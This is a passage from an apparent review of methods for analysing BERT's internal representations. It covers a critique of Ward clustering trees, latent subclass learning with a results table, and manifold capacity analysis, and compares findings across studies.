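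The tree of clusters invites another kind of over-reading. Each occurrence belongs to one cluster, and each cluster to one larger cluster, so Ward clustering turns any set of vectors into a hierarchy. Take eight invented names whose vectors differ in three independent ways:

- profession: 3 for footballers, −3 for politicians
- nationality: 2 for Germans, −2 for Spaniards
- position: 1 for the first word of a sentence, −1 for later words

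The algorithm first merges names that differ only in position, which leaves four clusters. Each of these merges increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 2. The algorithm then merges Germans with Spaniards in the same profession, for an increase of 16 each, and finally footballers with politicians, for an increase of 72. From the top down, the tree divides people by profession, then nationality, then position. But the vectors contain no such order, and nationality would come first if its values were larger than those for profession.

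Dalvi and colleagues describe BERT as learning a "morpho-semantic hierarchy" for decimals and a hierarchy of animals. The clustering tree alone is not enough evidence for this. A better test would use the offsets between groups, as Mikolov and colleagues did with "big" and "biggest". If the offset from German to Spanish footballers matches the offset from German to Spanish politicians, nationality is independent of profession. If the offsets have nothing in common, BERT may represent nationality separately within each profession.

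The labels in BCN partly make up for the rigid groups, since a researcher can collect every cluster labelled "Germany" and recover a property that the algorithm had split between them. This works only if annotators noticed the property and the algorithm stopped before merging clusters that differed in it. With K = 4 in the example, all four clusters mix first words with later ones, so no label could recover position. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by allowing several features per word.

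### Latent subclass learning

If other methods found similar groups, the groups would be less likely to be an artefact of Ward clustering. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) developed *latent subclass learning*, a method halfway between probing and clustering. They also worry that ordinary clustering mostly picks up dominant properties such as word form, so they use a simple yes-or-no task to direct the search.

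For names, the task is to decide whether a phrase is a named entity. The training data don't say whether it is a person, a place or a date. The classifier has 32 unnamed classes and gives the phrase a score for each. If S is the sum of e raised to the power of each score, the probability that the phrase is a named entity is

S / (1 + S)

With three classes and scores of 2, −1 and −3, S is about 7.8 and the probability is 89%. The phrase goes to the first class because it has the highest score. Training doesn't specify what each class should contain, so if one fills up with dates, the representations must make dates easy to separate.

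Left to itself, the classifier uses only a few classes. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the training objective. One rewards using many classes across the data, and the other rewards a clear choice for each phrase. They compared the classes with human labels using a score that is high if phrases in the same class share a label and phrases with the same label share a class. These are the results for BERT-large, with the effective number of classes in brackets:

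| Method | Types of named entity | Grammatical relations |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one class | 0.23 (1.0) | 0.11 (1.0) |
| Latent classes, without the added terms | 0.41 (2.9) | 0.18 (3.5) |
| Latent classes, with the added terms | 0.48 (7.0) | 0.22 (15.0) |
| Classifier trained on the human labels | 0.87 (8.6) | 0.84 (21.9) |

For named entities, the unnamed classes match human types much better than a single class does, but much worse than a classifier trained on the labels. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, they match poorly. This could mean that BERT organises relations differently from linguists, or that the method works poorly when there are many categories.

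The details partly agree with the clustering studies. BERT had clear classes for dates and organisations, and it grouped countries with nationalities, much as Sajjad and colleagues found a cluster of countries and related adjectives. It also grouped small numbers, up to about seven, with words like "first" and "second", separately from larger numbers. That fits the finding that BERT divides numbers more finely than part-of-speech tags do.

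Two studies seem to disagree about how BERT groups people. Michael and colleagues found that BERT grouped people with places and nationalities, while ELMo, an older model, had a separate class for people. Dalvi and colleagues found separate clusters in BERT for footballers, actors and surnames. Both may be right, because Michael and colleagues used only 32 classes for all entities, while Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 clusters, and a broad group of names can contain many narrow ones. The studies also used different versions of BERT, and Michael and colleagues combined all the layers.

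The agreement is valuable because the method doesn't rely on Euclidean distance. The classifier learns which dimensions to use, so it can ignore a rogue dimension. But it needs labels for the yes-or-no task, and those labels determine what kind of groups it can find. The number of classes also depends on the added terms, as the increase from 2.9 to 7.0 shows, so we can't use it to determine how many types of entity BERT distinguishes.

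### Manifold analysis

Mamou and colleagues borrowed a different approach from computational neuroscience. They treat all the vectors for one category, such as plural nouns, as a cloud of points called a *manifold*, and ask how many such clouds a space can hold before they become hard to separate. If we divide P categories in N dimensions into two groups at random, the *manifold capacity* is the value of P/N at which a flat boundary can separate the groups about half the time. A capacity of 0.1 in BERT's 768 dimensions would mean about 77 categories.

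They used BERT-base-cased, the same model as the founding study, with 80 frequent words, 33 part-of-speech tags, 61 semantic tags and several other sets of categories. They sampled 50 occurrences of each category and repeated the analysis five times. They ran one version with the word masked, so that BERT had to predict it, and another with the word visible.

Mamou and colleagues found that parts of speech and semantic tags became easier to separate from layer to layer when the words were masked. Dalvi and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their own finding that linguistic categories emerge with depth. But Dalvi and colleagues clustered unmasked words, for which Mamou and colleagues found the opposite trend. Capacity, their measure of separability, was highest near the input and then fell, steeply for individual words and more gently for parts of speech and other categories.

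The two results can both be right. Word identity dominates the distances between word representations at the embedding layer. If its influence then fades faster than that of part of speech, part of speech accounts for a growing share of the remaining distance. More clusters would then match a part of speech, even though the parts of speech had become slightly harder to separate. In that case, the rising curves for grammatical tags would not mean that BERT adds more grammatical information in each layer.

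Mamou and colleagues also found that part-of-speech categories emerge most strongly for words that can be several parts of speech, like "walk". A list of words and their usual tags can't explain this, so it is some of the best evidence that BERT uses context to organise words grammatically.

This method depends on human labels even more than latent subclass learning does. The researchers define every manifold by its tag, so they can measure how well BERT separates nouns from verbs but can't discover a group that has no tag, such as ice-hockey teams. Their results support the claim that BERT's space has more linguistic structure than an untrained network provides, but don't show whether the groups that Ward clustering finds are the right ones.
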